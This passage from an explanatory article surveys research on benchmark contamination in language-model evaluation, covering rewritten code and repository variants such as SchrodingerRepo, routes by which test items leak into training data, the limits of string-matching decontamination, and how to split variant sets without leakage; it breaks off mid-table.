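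CETBench shows that a language model is a poor substitute for running the tests on a rewritten program. GPT-4o would have missed about a fifth of the harmful changes made to copies of programs. CETBench doesn't test memorisation, because it doesn't compare programs the models had seen with programs they hadn't.

### Rewriting a whole benchmark

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied harmless rewrites to existing benchmarks, including CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions. The model must predict each function's output for a given input. The table gives pass@1 for two of the ten models tested, all from 2024.

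| Rewrite | Example | Functions it could change | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 800 | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Numbered names | `lst` → `var1` | 785 | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| Random names | `lst` → `QxL` | 785 | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Constants as sums | `5` → `7 - 2` | 455 | 46.7% | 40.3% |
| Different loops | `for` → `while` | 306 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Redundant conditions | adding `and ((8 > 6) or (8 < 6))` | 374 | 63.1% | 60.4% |

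After renaming, seven of the ten models scored between 1 and 3 points lower. The other three, from the StarCoder2 family, scored between 5 and 21 points lower. Guan and colleagues point out that these three were not trained to follow instructions, so their scores are less stable.

The larger falls are harder to interpret. The score for rewritten constants covers only the 455 functions that contain a suitable constant, while the original score covers all 800. If functions with constants are harder than the rest, part of the 19-point fall for DeepSeek V3 would have appeared without any rewriting. A fair comparison would use the original scores on the same 455 functions. Renaming applied to nearly every function, so this problem hardly affects the renaming scores.

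Guan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B by training it on CRUXEval for 20 passes, which roughly tripled its score on the original functions. They then tested it on functions rewritten with three combinations of changes. When the functions had new loops, constants and random names, the training made almost no difference to the score. The other two combinations left some of the gain. Heavy rewriting can therefore stop a model from benefiting from memorised answers, even when the correct answers stay the same.

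### Old and new bugs in disguise

If rewriting code lowers a model's scores because it hides familiar material, it should lower them less for code the model has seen less often. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, using real Java bugs from Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection, and GitBug-Java, which has bugs from January to October 2023.

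They rewrote each faulty function in up to nine ways, such as replacing names with synonyms, turning for-loops into while-loops and changing `a > b` to `b < a`. They excluded changes that would make the code look unnatural. Each model had ten tries at the original bug and ten at the rewritten one. A try with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet could include five proposed fixes, and succeeded if any of them passed all the tests.

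| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

On Defects4J, all seven models in the study did worse on the rewritten bugs. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. On GitBug-Java, two of the three models did no worse. GPT-4o-mini dropped 8.7 points, but on only 15 bugs.

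These figures include only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form. This selection raises the original scores, as it did with the reworded maths problems, and it matters most for weak models. StarCoder2 had 36 such bugs in Defects4J and had fixed most of them just once in ten tries, so luck probably explains much of its fall from 13.9% to 6.1%. But Claude and GPT-4o showed no fall on GitBug-Java, where the bugs were selected in the same way, so selection is a less likely explanation for their losses on Defects4J.

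GitBug-Java is still an imperfect control because it gave only 37 usable bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o. Its bugs are also no newer than the models' training data, which the researchers say ran to October or November 2023, though the fixes had had less time to spread.

De Koning and colleagues also measured familiarity for the four open models using negative log-likelihood, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of text. A file with a low average is easy for the model to predict, so it counts as familiar. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, rewriting tended to reduce performance most on the most familiar ones. The rank correlations were 0.30 for Gemma 2, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama 3.1, and the last two were only just statistically significant. For three of the models, the losses grew again on the least familiar bugs. Memorisation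 can't explain that, so rewriting must also make some code harder for models to handle.

An individual case in de Koning (2025), *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair*, the thesis behind this study, gives better evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to repair a text-formatting function from a popular Java library. When the function reaches a doubled quotation mark, it writes one out but does not move past it, so it repeats this until the computer runs out of memory. The correct repair adds one line that moves the position forward.

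Claude's repairs passed the tests in seven of ten tries on the original function and none of ten on the rewritten one, but it misidentified the cause of the bug in all twenty. In six of the tries on the original, it added the missing step in the right place without explaining it, alongside changes meant to fix a different fault. Memory seems the most likely source of that line. However, this is the only bug the thesis examined so closely, and de Koning chose it because the two versions gave such different results.

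### SchrodingerRepo: the same repository in disguise

A model has little to explore when a test consists of a single function. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, an AI agent has to find the fault in a large project before it can fix it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises the entire project at four levels and creates a new disguise each time from a random seed.

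At level 1, one language model paraphrases the bug report and leaves out details that don't affect the task. A second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.

**Level 2** changes the names that belong to the project, including file names. The system collects these names, splits them into parts and replaces each part consistently. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing `Query` changes in the same way. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.

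The files on disk keep their real names, so the renaming cannot break the program. A translator converts names between the agent and the repository. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet` and puts the disguised names into the result. It records which substitutions the agent has seen and reverses only those. A translation error could still confuse the agent.

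**Level 3: order.** The system shuffles the functions and classes within a file. It has to respect any dependency that Python needs at the moment it reads a definition. For example, a file might contain these three:

```python
class Record: ...
class Invoice(Record): ...
def total(invoices): ...
```

`Invoice` builds on `Record`, so `Record` must come before it. `total` can go anywhere, because Python looks up the names inside a function only when the function runs. Three of the six possible orders are valid. SchrodingerRepo represents such dependencies as a graph and picks a valid order at random. Other statements in the file stay where they are, and definitions can't move across them.

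**Level 4** changes the code itself. An AI agent rewrites the code around the fault in a different form, with instructions to preserve the behaviour, including the bug.

For levels 3 and 4, Chen and colleagues run the project's tests on each altered repository V and keep it only if

Pass_to_Pass(V) = 1 and Fail_to_Pass(V) = 0

The first condition means that every test that passed before still passes. The second means that the tests for the bug still fail. Without it, a rewrite could accidentally repair the bug and leave the agent nothing to solve. As with any rewrite, these tests can miss a change in behaviour. People also inspected 100 random tasks at each level and confirmed that the disguised and original versions described the same problem.

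When the agent has finished, the system compares each file in its final state with the same file in the original repository. If b is a file's original content, r its final content and C the set of files that differ, the submitted patch is

patch = all Diff(b, r) for the files in C

The patch uses the project's real names, so the official tests can be run on it as usual. It also includes any changes made at levels 3 and 4, so an undetected fault in a rewrite could count against the agent.

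Chen and colleagues applied levels 3 and 4 only to the files or passages that the reference fix changes, because reordering and rewriting every file in 500 tasks would have cost too much. Most of each repository therefore kept its original order and code.

### What the disguise cost

Each model attempted three differently disguised versions of every task. The table shows average pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified with each of the four levels applied alone, and then with all four together.

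| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1, bug report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2, names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Level 3, order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Level 4, code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The full disguise lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Its larger fall is consistent with the disguise hiding memorised material, though it was not tested on the other 200 tasks for comparison.

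New names accounted for most of the loss. For DeepSeek, they alone lowered the score as much as all four levels together, and for GPT-5.1 they accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points lost. The other levels added more for GPT-5.4-mini. Paraphrasing the bug report had no effect on either GPT model. Changes to order and code had small effects, some of which could be due to chance, but the limits on levels 3 and 4 may have kept them small.

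The disguise also increased the average number of actions the agents took per task, by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek. In the two models analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were moving around the repository, searching, reading and trying things out, rather than editing or testing. DeepSeek often ran small experiments, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched.

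In one task, Django (a framework for building websites) was overwriting a method that the user had defined. In the original repository, the agent searched the right folder for the method's name, found the fault almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, which renamed `get_%s_display` to `render_%s_label`, the agent listed files, read tests and configuration files, and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

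Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when models answered 144 questions about three other projects instead of fixing code. GPT-5.4-mini's score for answer quality fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, again mainly because of the names. DeepSeek's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43% more actions.

### Did the old names trigger memories or carry information?

A name can help a model by prompting it to recall a solution from the training data or by describing what the code does. Removing the name takes away both kinds of help.

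*When Names Disappear* (2025) provides direct evidence of memorisation. It asked models to predict the outputs of known programs for changed inputs. When the programs kept their original names, the models sometimes gave the output for the old input. This was clearest for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on programs from LiveCodeBench. When meaningless names replaced the originals, these errors fell sharply, often to zero. If the new names had only made the programs harder to read, the models would have made more errors, but that would not explain why they gave the old outputs less often.

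The evidence for the second is just as solid. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites research showing that people also do worse on programming tasks after names are changed, which isn't proof that they had memorised the code. Names can also contain useful information. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a function's input was called `lists` because it was a list of lists. GPT-4o mini correctly predicted that the function would return a list, but predicted a single number when the input was renamed `var1`.

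Models can partly manage without such hints. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), the share of algorithms that models recognised fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points when names were random.

Misleading names may be worse for a model than names that give no information. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that misleading names often shift a model's answers towards what the names suggest. This is a problem for SchrodingerRepo, which replaces Django's `QuerySet`, a set of database records, with `LedgerSuite`, which sounds like accounting software. Some of the other replacements are close to synonyms, such as `storage_engine` for `db`. The system thus removes some information and adds some that is false, and Chen and colleagues did not compare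 it with a version that uses neutral names.

Disguising code can also lower scores just by making the task more work. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the SWE-bench Verified repositories in ways meant to make agents read more files. They routed each import through a chain of four extra files, placed decoys next to the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files, without changing how the programs behaved. Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files the agents opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. This fall is larger than any in SchrodingerRepo, although Li and colleagues designed the changes to test reasoning across files rather than memory.

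### Issues newer than the model

Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, using 110 bug reports and similar issues from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. All the issues dated from after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have memorised their fixes. It solved 17.27% of them in the original repositories and the same share in the disguised ones.

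| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Later issues |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original → disguised | 46.8% → 35.6% | 17.3% → 17.3% |
| Change in actions | +76% | +8% |
| Change in text read | +255% | +22% |

The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues and does not make the tasks more difficult. The result is good evidence that the translator does not confuse agents so badly that they fail, but weaker evidence for their full conclusion. A success rate of 17.27% is 19 issues out of 110. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss here would have been four or five issues, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The later issues were also much harder for the model, and the disguise cannot lower the score on an issue that the model already fails. The researchers did not run this test on the other three models.

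The number of actions is more informative because it can rise whether or not the model succeeds. It rose by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the later ones. If the new names mainly removed useful descriptions, the model should have needed much more exploration on both sets. Losing ordinary information may explain an increase of roughly 8%, at least for this model, and familiarity would then explain most of the remaining increase on the old tasks.

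But the model may have known the projects without having memorised the fixes. An experienced Django programmer knows where Django's database code is, and would also lose time if someone renamed everything. Chen and colleagues observed that, among the later issues, the extra effort was greater in old and widely used projects. GPT-5.4-mini couldn't have memorised the fixes for these issues, so the difference suggests that general knowledge of a project matters.

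A better comparison would use new issues from the same projects as SWE-bench Verified. A model would know Django's names equally well in both sets, but could have memorised fixes only for the old issues. If the disguise lowered its success rate equally on old and new Django issues, the drop would come from its reliance on knowing Django. If the rate fell much more on the old issues, memorised fixes would be the more likely cause.

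## How do test items and their variants leak into training?

A model can have memorised a fix only if its training data contained that fix or an equivalent. Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders must infer its contents. A few developers publish theirs, and searches of that data show how test items get in and why filters miss them.

### Three routes

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a benchmark can influence a model before the model is tested. Most of its evidence concerns HumanEval and MBPP, the two sets of short Python exercises on which developers most often reported results at the time.

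The simplest route into training data is direct copying. The HumanEval team wrote new problems by hand, but this protected the problems only until publication. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of each problem and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact copies.

A company's users can also supply test items. Some paying users run benchmarks on a model, and the company may later train on a sample of what its users sent. Matton and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they gave an unnamed commercial system shortened HumanEval prompts that were too vague to determine an answer, and it returned the exact reference solutions. This is good evidence that the system had memorised the solutions, but they could just as well have come from GitHub.

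The second route is synthetic data, or training examples written by a model. Developers often have a model produce many of these from existing code or problems. Matton and colleagues found many prompts equivalent to HumanEval problems in evol-instruct, a popular collection of 110,000 coding prompts. When they added the collection to the training data of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned, did not change.

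This could have happened without anyone using HumanEval in the process, because there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises and a collection of 110,000 may cover most of them by accident. The flat LBPP score is also ambiguous, because the LBPP problems are harder and extra practice on easy exercises might not help with them.

In the third route, developers train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. This can inflate the score without any test item entering the training data, so it is not contamination in the usual sense. Suppose ten versions would each solve 70% of all problems like those in HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 problems, so chance alone would typically move a score by about 3.6 points. If the ten results varied independently, the best would average about 75.5%. Versions of one model tend to solve the same problems, so the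 real gain would be smaller.

The evidence for this route is the weakest of the three. Matton and colleagues show that some of 28 models ranked much lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. For example, Mistral Large fell from first to fifth and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth. But scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated overall, and a harder set of problems could reorder the models even without any selection.

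### How string matching works and what it misses

Developers try to block the first two routes by decontamination, which removes text that matches test items from the training data. The usual method breaks each test item into n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, and discards any training text that shares one. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, while GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters. The method is fast enough for huge collections and finds exact copies reliably.

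A filter that looks for runs of 13 matching words will miss many paraphrases. The earlier base sample was a request for "the sum of the numbers in a list that are greater than 10", and its paraphrase was "Add up every entry that exceeds 10 and give back the result". The two requests don't share even two consecutive words, so the filter would pass the paraphrase. Similarly, renaming one variable can break every long run in a short function without changing what the program does.

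String matching can also raise false alarms. Two unrelated algebra questions may both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough text for a match.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much a model can gain from text that passes such a filter. They had a language model reword the test items of three benchmarks, trained models on the reworded items, then tested those models on the originals.

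| Test | Model | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Training on translated test items also raised scores. Llama 2 13B reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on Chinese versions of the questions, and CodeLlama 13B reached 48.2% on HumanEval, a Python test, after training on solutions translated into C.

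These are worst cases because the models trained on a version of the entire test, and for MMLU they went through it 16 times. The filter was also bound to fail, since Yang and colleagues' procedure rewords each item until the filter no longer flags it. The experiment shows that a model can learn the answers from paraphrases that share no long run of words with the test, but not how often such paraphrases get past the filter in practice.

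Comparing meanings instead of strings can catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. It is hard to choose one cut-off that suits every subject. Questions on abstract algebra all resemble one another, so a low cut-off flags many pairs that aren't paraphrases, while a cut-off strict enough for algebra misses reworded questions in sociology.

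Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the closest training items, then had GPT-4 judge whether each one reworded the test item. They tested this on pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects and scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real matches with the share of real matches flagged. On reworded English questions, their method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 out of 1, while searching for shared runs of ten words scored 0. The test was fairly easy because the non-matching pairs were random, whereas the hard cases in real training data are similar problems that aren't equivalent.

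With this method, they found rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model. A small sample of The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub, contained rewordings of 31 (18.9%).

A match is harder to define for tests of knowledge. One of the 76 MMLU questions found in another training set asks which meat goes in a Reuben sandwich. The training item describes the sandwich, including the corned beef, and then asks the same question. A filter could remove this item, but removing every text that says a Reuben contains corned beef would stop the model from learning that fact.

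### Searching Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger search, looking for semantic duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one example, the task in an MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the reference solution uses a stack of unfinished lists. The training item does the same job with a recursive function and different names.

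The search had four steps:

1. They took a random 1% of the data from Olmo 3's main training and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text, and computed an embedding for each piece. This took about two days on eight high-end processors.
2. For each test problem, they ranked the pieces in each of five datasets by cosine similarity and kept 100 candidates, either the closest ones or a random draw from the top 0.1%.
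3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.
4. To measure the judge's errors, people labelled 190 pairs themselves.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. No duplicates turned up for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries.

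They then ran standard filters on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share that each would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule (13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined, including others | 10.87% | 0.57% |

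These low figures may understate how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already filtered the data by string matching before the search began, so the filters were mostly tested on items that the earlier filter had missed.

### Are the Olmo figures too low or too high?

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, mainly because they searched only 1% of the main training data. If a problem had 100 duplicates in the full data, a 1% sample would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing them all. They also checked only 100 candidates per dataset. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for just 28.4% of the problems, and the share of problems with a duplicate kept growing as they checked more candidates.

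The judge also missed some duplicates. It missed at most 4% of the pairs that people had labelled as the same task, but 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

False alarms, by contrast, can greatly inflate the number of problems that appear to have duplicates, even at a low error rate. The judge wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If such errors were independent, a problem with no duplicates would still have a 99% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The second check by Gemini 3 Pro is meant to remove these errors.

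False alarms can't explain the MBPP result. The closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems, and the judge accepted about 40% of the candidates from the top 0.1%, far above its error rate. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judge made few errors on unrelated contest problems, but the instructions for the second check were to count any pair in which the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, which may not be enough to solve the whole problem.

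It is also unclear what a developer should do about duplicates of MBPP problems. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that a collection of Python code would normally include. The finding is as much evidence that MBPP problems are ordinary as that developers were careless with the training data.

The search also found that one of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark the Olmo team had used to report results. String matching easily finds exact copies, but only if someone uses it to compare that training set with that benchmark. The team has since fixed the error.

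Olmo's data may not be typical. Companies that keep their training data secret often train on more text, including more synthetic rewordings, which would tend to produce more duplicates, though nobody outside those companies can check.

### Reworded GPQA questions in a German model

In July 2026, outsiders found reworded test questions in the published training data of Soofi S, a German-English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. The consortium's report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), explains how the questions got there.

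Many benchmarks have a training split for practice and a test split for scoring. The team had collected the training splits of 25 benchmarks, reworded them in English and German, and added them to the later part of the model's training. They did this deliberately, and it was within the rules because the test splits were supposed to stay out. But GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training split. Its test questions are in a single file labelled "train" by default, so the team's program, which selected files by label, included them.

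The reworded benchmark questions made up only about 0.05% of the data in that part of training. Over the same period, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the best-known portion of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Nobody was suspicious, because other scores were rising too, including a gain of 18.3 points on HumanEval. Droste and colleagues note that such slow inflation looks the same as real progress.

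The share of the 11-point gain that came from the leaked questions is unknown. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally scored 9.6 points higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA-Diamond. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training, but their training data also differed in ways other than the leaked questions.

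The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. It also found the same labelling problem in three other benchmarks that it hadn't used for evaluation. The Decoder reports that a separate check with withheld test data confirmed the remaining results, although Ellamind, the company that ran the check, belongs to the consortium.

To prevent a repeat, the team now checks each dataset against a list, based on the original publications, of which parts are safe to train on. It also screens the final data for n-grams shared with its tests. The list addresses the actual cause. The n-gram screen would catch copied questions but probably miss reworded ones like these.

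### Evidence of leakage from SWE-bench

Benchmarks built from public software projects are especially likely to leak into training data, because the code, the bug report and the fix are all online. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 such projects. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2 and two competing models had been trained on the tasks. GPT-5 received each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reproduce this information. It could change its approach after every reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

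The published examples vary in strength. In one, GPT-5.2 received only a task ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the exact condition from the fix, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the hint.

In another example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The fix for that task deleted those lines, so any agent attempting the task would see them in the old version of the file. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but is weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.

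OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks were affected. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, were right on up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and pandas, the best result was 53%.

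They also deleted the functions that each fix changes and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences (tokens are words or parts of words) in the models' code matched the real functions on SWE-bench, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

As with the SchrodingerRepo results, it is unclear whether models had memorised fixes or simply knew the projects. A report about scikit-learn's `linear_model` module practically names the folder, so Liang and colleagues also scored separately the reports that contained no file paths or import statements. Most of a repaired function is usually old code, which a model could know without having seen the fix. The seven outside projects were also popular, but some, such as PyTorch, are very large, which makes the right file harder to guess. The gap of 23 points suggests that models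 knew the SWE-bench projects unusually well, but it doesn't show how much they knew about the tasks themselves.

A newer benchmark, *SWE Atlas* by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), shows less sign of leakage. It has 284 tasks based on 18 open-source projects. For two kinds of task, restructuring code and writing tests, they compared the agents' work with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence that solutions had leaked. This is plausible because software engineers wrote new problem statements for the benchmark instead of reusing old bug reports. But this comparison is best at finding near-copies, and would tend to miss a model that had learned from a leaked solution and wrote its own version.

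### Leakage from making variants

Researchers can also cause leakage themselves. Suppose a team makes ten variants of each of 100 base samples, shuffles all 1,000 variants, and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Variants of the same base sample will then appear in both sets.

With this split, almost every test variant has close relatives in the training set. Each variant has nine siblings, and each sibling has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. The chance that all nine do is about

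0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005

or one in two million. On average, about seven of a test variant's nine siblings are in the training set. If they are paraphrases, the model has already trained on the same problem with the same answer, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

The remedy is to split the base samples first and let every variant follow its base sample:

```python
seeds = sorted({item["seed"] for item in items})
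rng.shuffle(seeds)
test_seeds = set(seeds[:len(seeds) // 5])

test = [item for item in items if item["seed"] in test_seeds]
train = [item for item in items if item["seed"] not in test_seeds]
```

| | Shuffling all variants | Splitting by base sample |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 800 variants, from practically all families | 800 variants from 80 families |
| Test set | 200 variants, from most of the same families | 200 variants from the other 20 families |
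| Average number of siblings in training | About 7 | 0 |

The second split gives a less precise score than 200 unrelated problems would. If a model solves 70% of 200 unrelated problems, the standard error is about 3 points. If it always solves either all or none of a family, the test effectively has 20 problems, and the standard error is about 10 points. Real families fall in between. Adding base samples reduces the error much more than adding variants does.

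### When two base samples are really one

Splitting by base sample prevents leakage only if the base samples are unrelated. Yang and colleagues found a problem in GSM8K's official training split and another in its test split that differ only in names and numbers. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half as old as his father and twice as old as his brother. The question asks for the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and the same relations hold when she turns 30.

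Both follow one template. If someone is c years old now and the relations hold at age a, the sum is

(2a − (a − c)) + (a/2 − (a − c)) = a/2 + 2c

which gives 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. If a team used both problems as base samples, Diane's family could end up in training and Emil's in the test. The split would look clean, but the model would have practised on new instances of the test problem.

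A benchmark's official training split can also contain simple rewordings of its test problems. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 79 of MATH's 5,000 test problems in its training split. In one pair, the test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

Shared source code can join two groups in the same way. The earlier `visit` function led to two questions, one about what it returns and one about the contents of a list partway through. A team that recorded them as two base samples could train on one and test on the other, although both require tracing the same program. Bug reports can overlap even more. OpenAI describes a change to the maths library SymPy that fixed three separately reported problems with one function. Three test items made from those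 reports would have different descriptions but the same reference fix.

To avoid this, a team can link any two base samples that share a template, a source file or a reference fix, and keep all linked samples on the same side of the split. If A shares a template with B, and B shares a source file with C, all three stay together. The groups can become very large. If each project were one group, SWE-bench Verified would have only 12 groups, too few for a precise test score. Links are also easy to miss when nobody has recorded where an item came from. In that case, the team can run the search by embeddings and a judge model on the two sides of the split.

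Even a perfect split between training and test puzzles controls only the team's own training. Spiesberger and colleagues divided ZebraLogic by original puzzle and trained Olmo 3 on one half, but many puzzles in the "unseen" half had already appeared verbatim in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

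## Does a lower score on variants prove memorisation?

A model that has memorised benchmark problems should do worse on variants of them, but a model that has never seen the problems may also do worse. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a new multiple-choice test from 118 rules that engineers had written for monitoring equipment such as boilers and chillers. Most questions describe the readings that triggered a rule and ask what a technician should do. When the researchers reworded the rules as ordinary prose, scores fell by an average of 4.2 points. When they inverted the conditions so that the original answer was wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time.

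The models are very unlikely to have memorised the questions, which had only just been written. They more likely associated certain equipment and readings with certain repairs and overlooked the inversion. Giving the old answer to a changed problem is therefore good evidence that a model missed the change, but it doesn't prove that the model had seen the original.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

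At least six other causes can lower a score on variants.

| Cause | Why the score falls | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder values | Larger or less convenient numbers lead to more slips | Let the model leave the arithmetic to a program, or compare variants with numbers of similar size |
| Ambiguous wording | A sensible reading leads to a different answer | Look for second readings and rescore without the affected items |
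| Wrong answers | The scoring rejects correct solutions | Have people solve a sample without seeing the official answers |
| Longer prompts | The model has more to read and more details to miss | Add harmless text of the same length to the originals |
| Originals chosen because models solved them | Luck inflated the original scores | Run the originals again and use only the second score |
| A variant writer that favours some models | The questions suit the writer and put other models at a disadvantage | Have several models write variants and compare the results |

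When problems are chosen because a model has solved them, its score can fall very sharply on a second attempt. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) includes a check on problems that three Claude models had all solved. When Haiku, the smallest of the three, retried the unchanged AIME problems, it got 59% of them wrong. If the second attempt had used variants, the same fall could have been mistaken for evidence of memorisation.

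*Phantom Gains* (2026) avoids this by measuring the solve rate twice. It chose 1,163 maths problems by how often a model solved them in 8 attempts, then estimated the solve rate again from 128 new attempts. Luck in the first 8 attempts can affect which problems are chosen, but it can't raise the second estimate.

When a model writes the variants, the bias this introduces mostly distorts comparisons between models. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write and grade translation tests, and each model ranked first on its own test. Part of the bias came from the grading and part from the test questions. *Silencer* (2025) also finds several sources of bias in model-generated benchmarks. Computing the answers with a program, as VeRA does, removes the grader's bias but not the bias in the questions.

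Testing the causes one by one takes a lot of work and may miss some. Researchers can instead make variants of a control benchmark in the same way. If the models don't know the control problems, any drop on their variants must have a cause other than memorisation. The SchrodingerRepo study did this with bug reports newer than the model, and VeRA does it with several maths benchmarks.

### VeRA's comparison of four benchmarks

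Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 on four benchmarks and on new instances of their problems, with five attempts at each question. The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 models.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on new instances | Change in points (95% interval) | Models that scored lower |
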